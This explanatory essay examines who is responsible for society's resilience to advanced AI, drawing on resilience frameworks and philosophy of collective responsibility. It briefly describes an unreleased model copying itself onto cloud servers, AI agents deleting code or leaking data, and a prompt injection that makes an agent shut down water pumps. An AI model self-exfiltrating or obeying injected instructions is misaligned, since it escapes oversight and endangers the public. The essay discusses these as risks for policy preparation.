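# Who is responsible for societal resilience against advanced AI when no institution owns it

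## What would it mean to own a society's resilience to AI?

Societal resilience to artificial intelligence is the ability of a society's systems, such as its hospitals, power grids, banks and elections, to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms that involve AI. Those harms include fraud with cloned voices, cyberattacks on infrastructure, engineered diseases, and AI systems that act outside human control. Much of the vocabulary comes from engineers, social scientists and civil servants, who have long tried to measure how well communities withstand natural disasters.

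Resisting a shock means making it less likely or less severe before it comes. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, so that someone who has designed a pathogen with an AI model's help cannot simply buy the parts. Absorbing a shock means keeping essential functions going while it lasts, as when a water company under cyberattack cuts off the infected part of its network and runs on backup systems. The company recovers by rebuilding its computers from offline copies, without paying a ransom. Adapting means changing something afterward, for example by requiring victims to report attacks to a body that studies them and tightens security standards. One measure can do several of these things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fifth verb, "identify", before these four and treats all five as work for companies,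 governments and others to do at the same time.

The verbs can describe conflicting goals. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, distinguish a society's capacity to cope immediately after a shock from its capacity to adapt over the longer term. They note that coping preserves a system, while adapting may require replacing it. A hospital that quickly gets its old software running again after a cyberattack has recovered, but it has also restored whatever weakness let the attackers in.

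### How resilience differs from making models safe

Much of the effort to manage risk from advanced AI goes into the models themselves. Companies train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, or limit who gets access. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such steps capability-modifying interventions. It contrasts these with adaptation, which changes the rest of society to reduce the harm from AI, taking as given what AI can do and who has it.

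Bernardi and colleagues base their framework on a causal chain in which someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Capability-modifying interventions target development and spread. Adaptation targets the later steps, and they divide it into avoiding the harmful use, defending against the first harm, and remedying the damage that follows.

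Their running example is spear phishing, fraudulent email written for a particular target. A criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state. To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. To defend against it, the company can train staff to spot the emails and let only a few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. As a remedy, it can keep some false documents on its servers, so that the buyer cannot trust the stolen files. None of these steps changes the model. In terms of the four verbs, avoiding and defending are mostly ways to resist, and remedies mostly help a society absorb and recover. Adapting, in the sense of learning, is closer to what Bernardi and colleagues call resilience itself, which is the capacity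 to keep assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked.

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why fixing the models isn't enough. First, training keeps getting cheaper, so more groups, including smaller ones, can build systems that were once out of reach. The language model GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, safeguards fail, or people remove them. Third, restricting a model's knowledge of virology hinders students as well as terrorists. The first reason probably applies most widely, since it would hold even if every leading company behaved impeccably.

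Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents to AI. Perrow held that in complex systems with tightly linked parts, failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, no matter how good the safety devices are. Jackson expects the same once firms connect AI agents, programs that act on their own, to such systems. A lasting strategy should therefore focus less on how companies develop models than on how and where people deploy them. This argument is an analogy, but the early incidents Jackson lists, such as agents that wiped a company's code or leaked sensitive data, fit it well enough.

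Bernardi and colleagues offer adaptation as a complement to prevention, much as flood defences complement cuts in carbon emissions. Road safety is a precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the framework, recounts that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Cars gained seat belts and crumple zones, and society adapted through speed limits, safety campaigns and new attitudes to drink-driving.

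As of 2026, efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven. Routines for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against harms from AI, so whoever takes charge of resilience will also have to find out what works.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

"Who is responsible for this?" can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his job, and for the loss of the ship because he caused it. He was also legally responsible, because the courts found against him, and morally responsible for the deaths. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan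 and colleagues, 2023) applies these distinctions to AI. Because the captain is responsible in nearly every sense at once, a dark staircase is a better example for telling the senses apart.

Suppose the light on the stairs of a block of flats has gone out. A visitor trips over a scooter that a small child left on a step, and breaks a wrist. The child and the dead bulb both helped cause the fall, since a cause in this sense needs neither fault nor a mind. Replacing bulbs is the caretaker's task. Whether the caretaker is also to blame depends on control and knowledge, the conditions that Porter and colleagues set for moral responsibility. A caretaker who knew about the bulb and had a spare deserves blame, but one who hadn't been told and had no reason to check probably does not.

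If the caretaker was negligent, the management company that employs the caretaker may be liable, meaning a court can make it pay, even though nobody from head office went near the stairs. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, notes that it can fall on someone who made no causal contribution. Finally, the head of the management company has to go to the residents' annual meeting and explain what happened. The residents can ask awkward questions and hire somebody else.

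Cause, blame and liability all concern the fall after it has happened. Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame, sanction or liability for a past event. The caretaker's task is a forward-looking responsibility, the duty to see that something gets done or does not happen. Resilience depends mainly on forward-looking responsibility, since damages awarded after a blackout do not keep anyone's ventilator running during it. The threat of punishment does deter people in advance, which is why Bernardi and colleagues count it as a way of avoiding harmful use. But it does not determine whether a water company, a ministry or a software firm should run the drill. *What's my role?* lists the ways in which assigning tasks goes wrong: nobody assigns them, two parties both get them, or nobody tells the person who has them.

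The residents' meeting introduces another element, being responsible *to* someone. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm in warfare with AI, adopts advice from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI to ask to whom an agent is responsible. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information.

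### Four things an owner needs

An owner is a named body that has a duty to get a task done, the authority and money to do it, and a forum to which it must answer. This definition borrows from Porter and colleagues, who hold that a task suits its holder only if it is clearly stated, achievable with the means and support available, and compatible with the holder's other duties.

A modest example of resilience shows why each part matters. Suppose every hospital in a country should be able to work for a week without its AI systems. The obvious body to arrange this is an emergency-planning unit in the health ministry.

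Suppose first that the unit has powers, a budget and a parliamentary committee it answers to every spring, but its remit is floods and epidemics, and no law or minister has ever given it responsibility for AI. It never schedules the AI drill, and nobody has broken a rule. The United Kingdom is close to a real case. In 2026 the government ran a National Capabilities Assessment, led by the Cabinet Office, to test how well it could respond to emergencies. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) found that no body owns the job of working out, across departments, what an AI crisis would demand. They describe this as a gap but don't say who should fill it.

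If the unit had the duty but not the authority, it could not order a hospital to hold a drill or make a software supplier disclose how its product fails. It would write guidance instead, which some hospitals would follow, and when one of the others collapsed, the committee would summon the unit. An individual can end up in the same position. In 2018 a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and the safety driver alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the driver was negligent, but they use the case to illustrate a "liability sink", the person nearest to the accident who bears the liability for decisions that others made further up the chain.

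A unit without money looks much better on paper, because it has the legal duty and the power to give orders. It tells every hospital to prepare, and every hospital returns a form saying it has, but the unit has only two staff and nobody visits to check. Mengesha and colleagues see a similar weakness in the new laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents. These laws rely on whoever receives the report being able to trace the cause, contain the damage and repair it, which takes analysts and equipment.

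A missing forum is the hardest absence to notice because at first everything works. The unit runs good drills for two years. Then a bad flu winter uses up the budget, the drills lapse, and no one asks about them. Publishing the results online would not be enough because, as Bovens points out, transparency does not by itself bring scrutiny from any particular forum. The forum can rely on others for enforcement. Ombudsmen and audit offices can usually expose a failing but not force anyone to fix it, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. But any forum needs a standard to judge by, and one barely exists for AI resilience. When Gandhi and colleagues tried out their indicators on Australia, they could list things to improve, but without an agreed baseline they found it hard to say whether the country's resilience was adequate.

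### Who holds which parts

Discussions of AI resilience often refer to four kinds of organisation. A developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains advanced AI models. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank with an AI helpdesk, that uses an AI system or offers it to others, whether or not it trained the model. An operator is a company or public utility that runs critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, finance and communications whose failure would seriously harm a country. An agency is a government body with a public task, sometimes limited to one sector. These categories overlap. For example, a power company that manages its grid with AI is both an operator and a deployer.

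Each of them has some of what an owner needs. A developer can alter or withdraw its own model, but has no say over a hospital's backups. A deployer decides how far its staff come to depend on a system. The operator controls its own network and not the neighbouring one. An agency may have legal powers and a legislature to answer to, within the limits of its remit. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, draws the conclusion that no single actor has authority or control across all the domains involved, although a good response needs them to act together. (The costs of preparing also fall on whoever prepares while the benefits spread to everyone, which does not help.)

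Mengesha and colleagues propose a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. Who would detect it? Which agency would own the problem, whom should it consult, and what law would let it make the cloud company switch the machines off? In their pilot study, scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system called for as many as 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated. None of the required capabilities had a substitute, so a state with most of them may be no better off than a state with none. These results are tentative because the team assigned the ratings itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list.

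The underlying worry does not depend on those ratings, and Hurricane Sandy illustrates it just as well. After the storm struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. An airport with a perfect owner would have had the same trouble, because the weak point was its dependence on roads and railways.

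A developer, deployer, operator or agency may well have the duty, the authority and the money to do some task within its own organization, and a forum to answer to for it. Many bodies have some of these four things for the resilience of society as a whole, but none has all of them.

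## How can everyone contribute to a failure and no one be responsible for it?

In a hypothetical case, an ambulance service ranks emergency calls with an AI system. A developer trained the underlying model and updated it in March. A software firm that builds dispatch products on the model tested the update on last year's calls. The ambulance service used to drill its staff in sorting calls by hand, but stopped to save on overtime, and the health ministry never asked about the drills. One night the system ranks several heart attacks too low, the staff take too long to step in, and patients die. All four bodies contributed to the deaths, and each can point to something worse that another did.

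Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, arguing that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, defines the problem more strictly. According to the definition quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it arises when one can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not any of the individuals. Under Thompson's version, by contrast, some individuals may be responsible but hard to identify.

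A developer, a software firm, an ambulance service and a ministry are not much of a collective. But the book also covers what it calls occasional collections, whose members share no aim although one could reasonably expect them to band together to prevent a harm. (Its case study is a manure-processing plant in the Netherlands, which involved farmers, agricultural organisations, a ministry and the European Community.)

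Following van de Poel and Zwart, *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* notes that the problem can be backward-looking or forward-looking. The ambulance service had a forward-looking problem from the day it cancelled the drill, long before there was a death to investigate.

### The boss, the group and the individual

Thompson objected to both of the usual ways of assigning responsibility, which are to blame the person at the top or the group as a whole. Bovens (2005), in *Public Accountability*, describes the problems with each. Making the minister or chief executive answer for everything is appealing because everyone knows whom to summon. But news of trouble reaches the top late or incomplete, and parliaments in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands have tended to hold ministers to account only for what they personally knew about and could influence. Making every member answer for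 the whole organisation is even cruder. In the fraud at Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, it would treat a director who ordered secret accounts the same as a statistician who only processed data. A court can punish the organisation itself, but if it is a public body, taxpayers pay the fine.

Thompson's alternative, in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), is personal responsibility, which depends on whether someone's act or omission helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and without compulsion. Officials tend to offer the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true in a large organisation, where one official can easily replace another. But if it excuses the first person, it also excuses the replacement, and so on until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if, with no other sufficient cause present,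 the outcome would not have happened without it. Ignorance is a poor excuse when the official should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The manager who cancelled the ambulance drill can be responsible without having known which night the software would fail. Officials who plead that they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on more spending on safety.

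Describing the failure narrowly also helps identify who was responsible. Probably only a few people were responsible for the lack of drills since the spring, even though no one person caused the deaths.

Thompson admits that this has limits. The individual mistakes behind an oil spill or a financial crisis are often small compared with the damage, and the combined blame that people deserve for them does not match it. Officials also move on before their decisions take effect, so an organisation's conduct comes from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Thompson therefore proposes appointing particular people to watch how an organisation works and to change its structure or recommend changes. If they neglect this, it will be clear whom to blame for the next disaster, however many people contributed to it. These overseers should be both independent and well informed,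 which is difficult because the best information tends to come from friends inside the organisation. Thompson concedes that the scheme also increases the number of people involved, though the new ones have clearer duties.

### A decision that no member holds

A group can also go wrong even when every member reasons well and answers honestly. Suppose three agencies must decide whether to start testing how hospitals cope without their AI systems. They agree to act only if the risk is serious and the job is theirs.

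| | Is the risk serious? | Is it ours to handle? | Should we act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity agency | Yes | No | No |
| Health agency | No | Yes | No |
| Emergency-planning agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agency applies the agreed rule correctly. Yet the minutes will record a combination of views that no single agency holds: that the risk is serious, that the agencies are responsible for handling it, and that they will do nothing.

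The pattern comes from a puzzle about courts, in which most of the judges find that there was a valid contract, most find that the defendant breached it, and most find that the defendant is not liable. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows more generally that a group taking a majority vote on each of several connected questions can reach inconsistent answers even when each member's own answers are consistent. It also proves that no voting rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, gives all members equal weight, and settles every question by the same method from the votes on that question alone.

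A group therefore has to choose between following its members on every question and having a coherent position. The three agencies could base their decision on the two premises and act, even though two of them oppose acting. Or they could stand by their refusal to act and reject one of the premises. An agency with a full workload will probably find it easiest to decide that the job was never its responsibility.

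Agencies seldom vote together like this, but the same problem can develop through decisions made at different times. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. Similarly, a government might call an AI risk serious in one year's risk assessment, make a department responsible for it by statute the next year, and then fail to fund the work in the following budget, with a different majority behind each decision.

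### When is there really nobody?

Two of the agencies in the table above voted against acting, so it is easy to see who stopped them from acting. The example needs a third premise to produce a case in which nobody seems responsible. Suppose the agencies agree to stay out only if hospitals already test themselves often enough, the tests are realistic, and the hospitals fix the faults they find.

| | Often enough? | Realistic? | Faults fixed? | Should we stay out? |
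|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity agency | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Health agency | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Emergency-planning agency | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the majority view on each of the three premises decides the matter, the agencies stay out, even though they all wanted to step in. Pettit has argued that no individual is responsible for such a result, because everyone opposed it.

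Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call an outcome for which no individual is responsible a responsibility void. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome when three conditions hold. The person must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong. Their conduct must have been a cause of the outcome, meaning a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient to produce it. And they must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

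They deny that Pettit's case is a void, because the members did have an alternative. The cybersecurity agency could have made staying out less likely by answering no to all three questions, whatever it believed. There is a void only if insincere voting is ruled out. This reply seems right for a parliament, since politicians often vote tactically. It is less convincing for expert bodies. An agency that calls a test unrealistic when it believes otherwise has falsified a finding, and few people would call that a reasonable alternative.

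*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) confirms that this procedure cannot produce a responsibility void if members are free to answer insincerely, but shows that other procedures can. A group avoids such voids if, on each question, an extra yes can only push the decision one way. Each member then knows which answers make a bad result less likely, and is partly responsible for that result if they don't give them. If a yes could help or hurt depending on how others answer, a member may have no safer vote to cast.

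Responsibility voids can also arise without a committee. In an example from Braham and van Hees, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where, and each must guess between Grand Central Station and the Café Central. They guess differently, and neither is responsible for their failure to meet because neither had an option with better odds. Two ministries that each send a crisis team to the other's building are in the same position during the crisis, though someone could have settled the meeting place months before.

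Better rules could eliminate voids, but they would allow what Braham and van Hees call fragmentation, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee chooses between Alice and Ben, who are both social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is tied until the chair votes for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the hiring of a man, but not of a social choice theorist. Braham and van Hees prove that any set of rules that prevents both voids and fragmentation must have a dictator, someone who can force any outcome whatever the others do.

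They would rather accept fragmentation than voids or a dictator. The theorem shows only that some combination of choices will cause trouble, not that trouble is common, and it treats almost any feature of an outcome as something people can be responsible for. Still, it suggests that people who share control of resilience should expect to argue about who was responsible for which part, and that such arguments don't prove the arrangement was badly designed.

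### What computers add

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. One is the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a failure and no one is clearly responsible. Her example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and too much confidence in the machine all contributed. The other barriers are treating bugs as inevitable and therefore no programmer's fault, blaming the computer itself, and the software industry's practice of claiming ownership of its products while disclaiming liability for them.

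These barriers mainly make it harder to assign blame after harm. The belief that bugs are inevitable also affects work done beforehand. It may lead a programmer to look less hard for errors, but it also gives an ambulance service good reason to keep up its drills.

Nissenbaum recommended clear standards of care for software and strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. Strict liability can compensate victims without a court having to work out how each person contributed to the harm, but it does not determine who, if anyone, is to blame.

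Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it, which requires being able to predict, at least roughly, what it will do. A machine that keeps changing its own rules as it learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, even in principle. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

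The argument probably requires too much foresight before someone can be held responsible. Thompson's standard for executives requires only that they know mistakes of a certain kind are likely. The developer of the ambulance model could not have predicted which calls it would rank too low, but anyone who sells a model for emergency work should expect it to get some calls wrong. A developer might still be blameless for a kind of failure that nobody had reason to expect. That leaves a much smaller responsibility gap than the one Matthias described.

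Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) divides the problem into four gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for the harm, as Matthias feared. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain their own conduct to those it affects, as when a dispatcher cannot tell a widow why her call had to wait. A public accountability gap is the same failure before a public forum, as when the health ministry cannot explain the system's decisions to parliament. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design, buy or use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to keep it from doing harm.

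Culpability, the two kinds of accountability, Matthias's gap, and Braham and van Hees's voids mostly concern what happens after harm, while active responsibility concerns the work that nobody did beforehand. A gap in active responsibility can open even when the machine is predictable. Cancelling the drill would have been just as dangerous if the dispatch software had been thirty years old.

### No one responsible, or too many?

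Some philosophers deny that there is any responsibility gap. John Danaher summarizes Daniel Tigard's version of the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace responsibility for what a machine does to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine can't properly be blamed either, then nobody is responsible and it is a mistake to demand that somebody should be.

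This argument about blame is hard to fault. Sometimes terrible things happen and no one is guilty, and searching for culprits can then do more harm than good. But the argument does not address the forward-looking problem. Even if nobody deserves blame for the missing ambulance drill, the staff still cannot sort calls by hand. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* discusses another solution, in which people voluntarily take on the responsibility that a gap leaves unassigned. If somebody volunteers, this could close an active responsibility gap.

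Other sceptics think that many hands produce too many responsible parties. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) calls it "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility runs short when people act together. A case in *Being implicated* provides a good test. An earthquake pins a man under a beam, and three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him calling and walk on because the weather is bad. Any two of them could have lifted the beam, but one alone could not, and the man dies. Nobody's indifference explains the death by itself, since a single helper would have failed. But any two absences were enough to ensure his death, and each absence was a necessary part of such a pair. By Braham and van Hees's causal test, all three passers-by therefore contributed to the death, and each could have gone to look instead of walking on.

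*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that when strangers fail to act together like this, there is no group responsibility beyond each person's own. This also seems to describe the ambulance deaths better than a responsibility void does. The manager who cancelled the drill, the ministry official who never asked about it and perhaps the engineers who tested the update are each responsible for part of what went wrong.

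Having too many responsible parties can be as bad for getting work done as having none. *The duality of shared responsibility*, a paper on international law, warns that sharing responsibility can make it harder to determine who is responsible for what, and so create new gaps. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of Swedish research funders, raises the same worry about putting clinical research into practice, a task that may end up being no one's if everyone is responsible for it. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, if an AI system is biased because the English language is, the whole community of English speakers, past and present, seems to bear some of the responsibility. That may be true, but responsibility spread so widely doesn't give anyone in particular a task.

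### AI supply chains

Thompson and Bovens wrote mainly about single organisations, where somebody at the top can at least order an inquiry. AI systems often have no such person. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* makes this point about automated cars, whose parts and software often come from scattered networks with no clear hierarchy, so it is hard to determine in advance who is in command. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) describe the same problem in AI services in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. Several companies supply parts of a system and pass data to one another while it runs, often across borders, and the system's behaviour depends on all of them working together.

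AI agents may extend these chains until there is nobody left to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) considers an agent that is built on open-source code from developers around the world, earns enough to pay for its own servers, and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then does harm, there may be no human or company to sue. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owner is out of reach. A court could likewise treat the agent as a legal person and confiscate its funds or "arrest" its software.

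The proposal identifies whom to sue, but its practical value depends on whether the agent has assets worth seizing. Unlike a ship, an agent might hold little more than the money for its next month of server time. The proposal is also mainly a remedy for harm already done.

The accountability horizon, the more useful idea for preparation in Cobbe, Veale and Singh's paper, is the point in a supply chain beyond which a participant can no longer see who is involved or what they are doing. A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers, but not necessarily its suppliers' suppliers. The ambulance service knew the firm that sold it the dispatch product, but may never have heard of the model's developer. If so, no one there knew that the model had changed in March or had any reason to bring back the drill that spring.

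## Who ought to take on a task that belongs to no one?

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to do something. Her example was a subway car in which one passenger attacks another while a few strangers look on. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) discusses a version in which the attacker is stronger than any one witness, but any two could stop the beating by acting together, and nobody intervenes. Blaming a witness for not taking on the attacker alone would be harsh, so it is hard to say exactly what any of them did wrong.

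Held answered that the collection is responsible for failing to act as a group, so every member shares the responsibility, though perhaps in very different proportions. Held also allowed that in some cases each person is responsible only for not helping to turn the collection into an organised group. Most gaps in AI resilience look more like this second case. In the subway example, everyone can see what to do, and any passenger can help about as well as another. But nobody can see at a glance how a country should prepare its hospitals to lose their AI systems, and somebody has to divide the work among engineers, nurses and lawyers before any of them can start.

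Holding every member responsible can mean blaming people who did nothing wrong. Schmid imagines a passenger who calls the police, asks the others for help and gets no reply. This passenger has done nothing wrong, but still belongs to the collection that failed. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, raises the more basic problem that blame presupposes an agent who did something intentionally. If not preventing the harm is enough to share the blame, there is no limit to who shares it. Petersson thinks that some loose groups qualify as agents, but only if their members see themselves as acting, or failing to act, as a unit. A software firm and a health ministry that have never met don't see themselves this way.

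### A duty to start a group

In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), the philosopher Stephanie Collins accepts that a crowd cannot have duties and asks what follows for the people in it.

1. Only a moral agent can have a duty to act.
2. A group is a moral agent only if it has enough structure, which in practice means a way of making decisions.
3. Nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do.
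4. There are good things that only a structured group can do, and sometimes no such group exists.
5. In those cases nobody has a duty to do the good thing itself, since the individuals are unable to and the group isn't there.
6. Individuals can still take steps towards forming a group, and under certain conditions they have a duty to take them.
7. Once the group exists, it acquires the duty to do the job.

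Collins argues that the duty to organise falls on people who already exist, and bases it on the value of what the group could do. Her argument therefore doesn't place a duty on an agent that does not yet exist. It also explains why people might be obliged to set up a body to provide something good even when no one is obliged to provide it yet. In a town with no fire brigade, for example, nobody is failing in a duty to turn up with a fire engine, but the townspeople still have good reason to found a brigade to protect their houses.

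A more worrying problem is that a duty to take steps is so easy to fulfil. Ten companies can each send someone to a meeting on AI resilience and sincerely offer to help, and the meeting can still end with no body in charge. Every company has then arguably done its duty, but the work remains undone. *Collective Duties of Beneficence* explores a stronger view, on which an unorganised group can itself be obliged to prevent a harm if there is evidence that it could and its members know this or should. The group would not fulfil that duty just by meeting. But each company still has to decide what to do first, and on either view the advice is probably to start organising.

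### The state is already a group

In *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the opening chapter of *Group Duties*, Collins divides groups into three kinds. A collective has a group-level procedure for making decisions that can take moral considerations into account. A coalition has no such procedure, but its members openly share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it. Any other set of agents is a combination. Only collectives can have duties of their own. Members of coalitions and combinations can have coordination duties, which require each member to respond to the others in order to bring about an outcome or form a collective.

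OpenAI, a bank, a water company and a ministry are each a collective. Water companies taken together are not, and they may not even be a coalition. Collins says that bankers who each want only their own bank to survive are not a coalition, because their goals differ. By the same reasoning, a hundred water companies that each want to protect their own network are a mere combination. This matters because only members of a coalition may plan on the assumption that the others will do their part.

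Collins's main example of a collective is the United Kingdom, which has a parliament, ministries and courts and can make decisions that no single citizen makes. In *Group Duties*, a review of Collins's book, Gendreau (2020) explains that coordination duties arise only when no other group is better able to meet the need. So resilience to AI is a less desperate case than the subway in a country with a working government, because the state can already hold the duty. This is true even if the state has not assigned any of its parts to work out what an AI crisis would require, as Mengesha and colleagues found in Britain.

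If the state has such a duty, the people in it have what Collins calls membership duties: they must use their own roles to help the state do what it should. A Cabinet Office official who notices the gap ought to press for someone to fill it. Ordinary citizens have a weaker version of this duty, and Collins adds in *Beyond Individualism* that individuals should signal that they are willing to coordinate with others. Relations between countries are more like the subway case. If the runaway model in Mengesha and colleagues' scenario reached servers in six countries, no world government could order all six to act, so each state's duty would mainly be to help set up some arrangement in advance.

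### Dependence, connection and power

A state that accepts its duty still has to decide who will do the work, and blame is not a reliable guide to that choice. *The Tripartite Model* suggests that a member's share of a group's duty may depend on how much power the member has, while their share of the blame may depend on how much they contributed to the wrong.

A town's water company might run its pumps with an AI agent that a software firm built on a developer's model. An attacker could hide instructions in data that the agent reads and make it shut the pumps down. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri et al., 2026) describes this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, as a problem with the architecture of such agents, which may fail to distinguish a user's request from text from other sources. The task is to make sure that the town has drinking water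 for a week if the attack succeeds. The developer, the software firm (the deployer), the water company (the operator), the state and the town's citizens could all help.

The political theorist Robert Goodin would ask whom the residents depend on. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog post on Goodin's work, says that people have special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that those others are vulnerable to their choices and actions. These responsibilities hold whether or not they promised anything. According to the publisher's summary of *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin argues that the same principle puts state welfare services morally on a par with what we do for family and friends, and extends our responsibilities to foreigners and future generations.

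Under Goodin's rule, the town's water company is responsible first, because residents cannot switch to another supplier, and the state is responsible second, because residents will turn to it if the company fails. The software firm's responsibility is smaller but grows with sales. As Simons and colleagues note, a society becomes more exposed to a technology's failures when companies build it into critical infrastructure. So on Goodin's view, a firm that persuades fifty water companies to hand over control of their pumps has taken on responsibilities to fifty towns, regardless of the liability terms in its contracts.

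In a passage that Thom Brooks quotes, David Miller, another political theorist, says it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it, so we must hold somebody responsible for relieving it. Miller identifies who that is by looking at the connections between the sufferers and possible helpers. A helper may have caused the suffering, be to blame for it, have benefited from it, be able to relieve it, or belong to the same community as the sufferers. Miller gives these connections no fixed ranking, so we have to weigh them case by case.

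Miller had existing suffering in mind, but nobody in this town has gone thirsty yet. To apply his criteria of causation, blame and benefit here, we have to ask who is now adding to the danger, whether they are being careless, and who profits in the meantime. Kahn offers some support for this extension in *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, arguing that those who are likely to contribute to structural injustice in future have precautionary duties in the present. The attacker would be most to blame for an attack but can't be expected to prepare the town for it, which is a good reason to include the ability to help on the list.

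That ability combines how effectively someone can help with how much they would lose by helping. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a blog post about Miller's theory, quotes the complaint that a principle of capacity "seems to blend together" the two. The strongest swimmer on a beach is the most likely to save a drowning child, but might also have a bad heart, which would make the rescue more dangerous for them. The town's water company knows its pumps and could best fit them with manual controls. If the company is small, the bill might hurt it badly, while a leading AI developer could easily afford it.

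In her work on global injustices such as sweatshop labour, Iris Marion Young held that everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for changing them, whether or not they are to blame. What each participant should do depends on how much power they have over the process, how privileged they are by it, how much interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together. Victims share this responsibility too, because nobody has a greater interest in change. The risk to the town's water is not quite an injustice in this sense, but it starts to resemble one if some people profit while others risk losing their water.

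Schwenkenbecher (2013) quotes Young's remark that responsibility is "more outcome oriented" than duty, and notes that responsibility leaves more discretion about how to act. That discretion works well for a shopper deciding what to do about sweatshops, but less well in the water company's case. The software firm, the ministry and the residents' association might each choose another way to help, leaving the pumps without manual controls.

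The table applies all three accounts to the town. Several of the entries are debatable, and they would be different for a different task.

| | Goodin: do residents depend on them? | Miller: do they add to the danger? | Miller: do they benefit? | Miller: can they keep water flowing? | Miller: same community? | Young: main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
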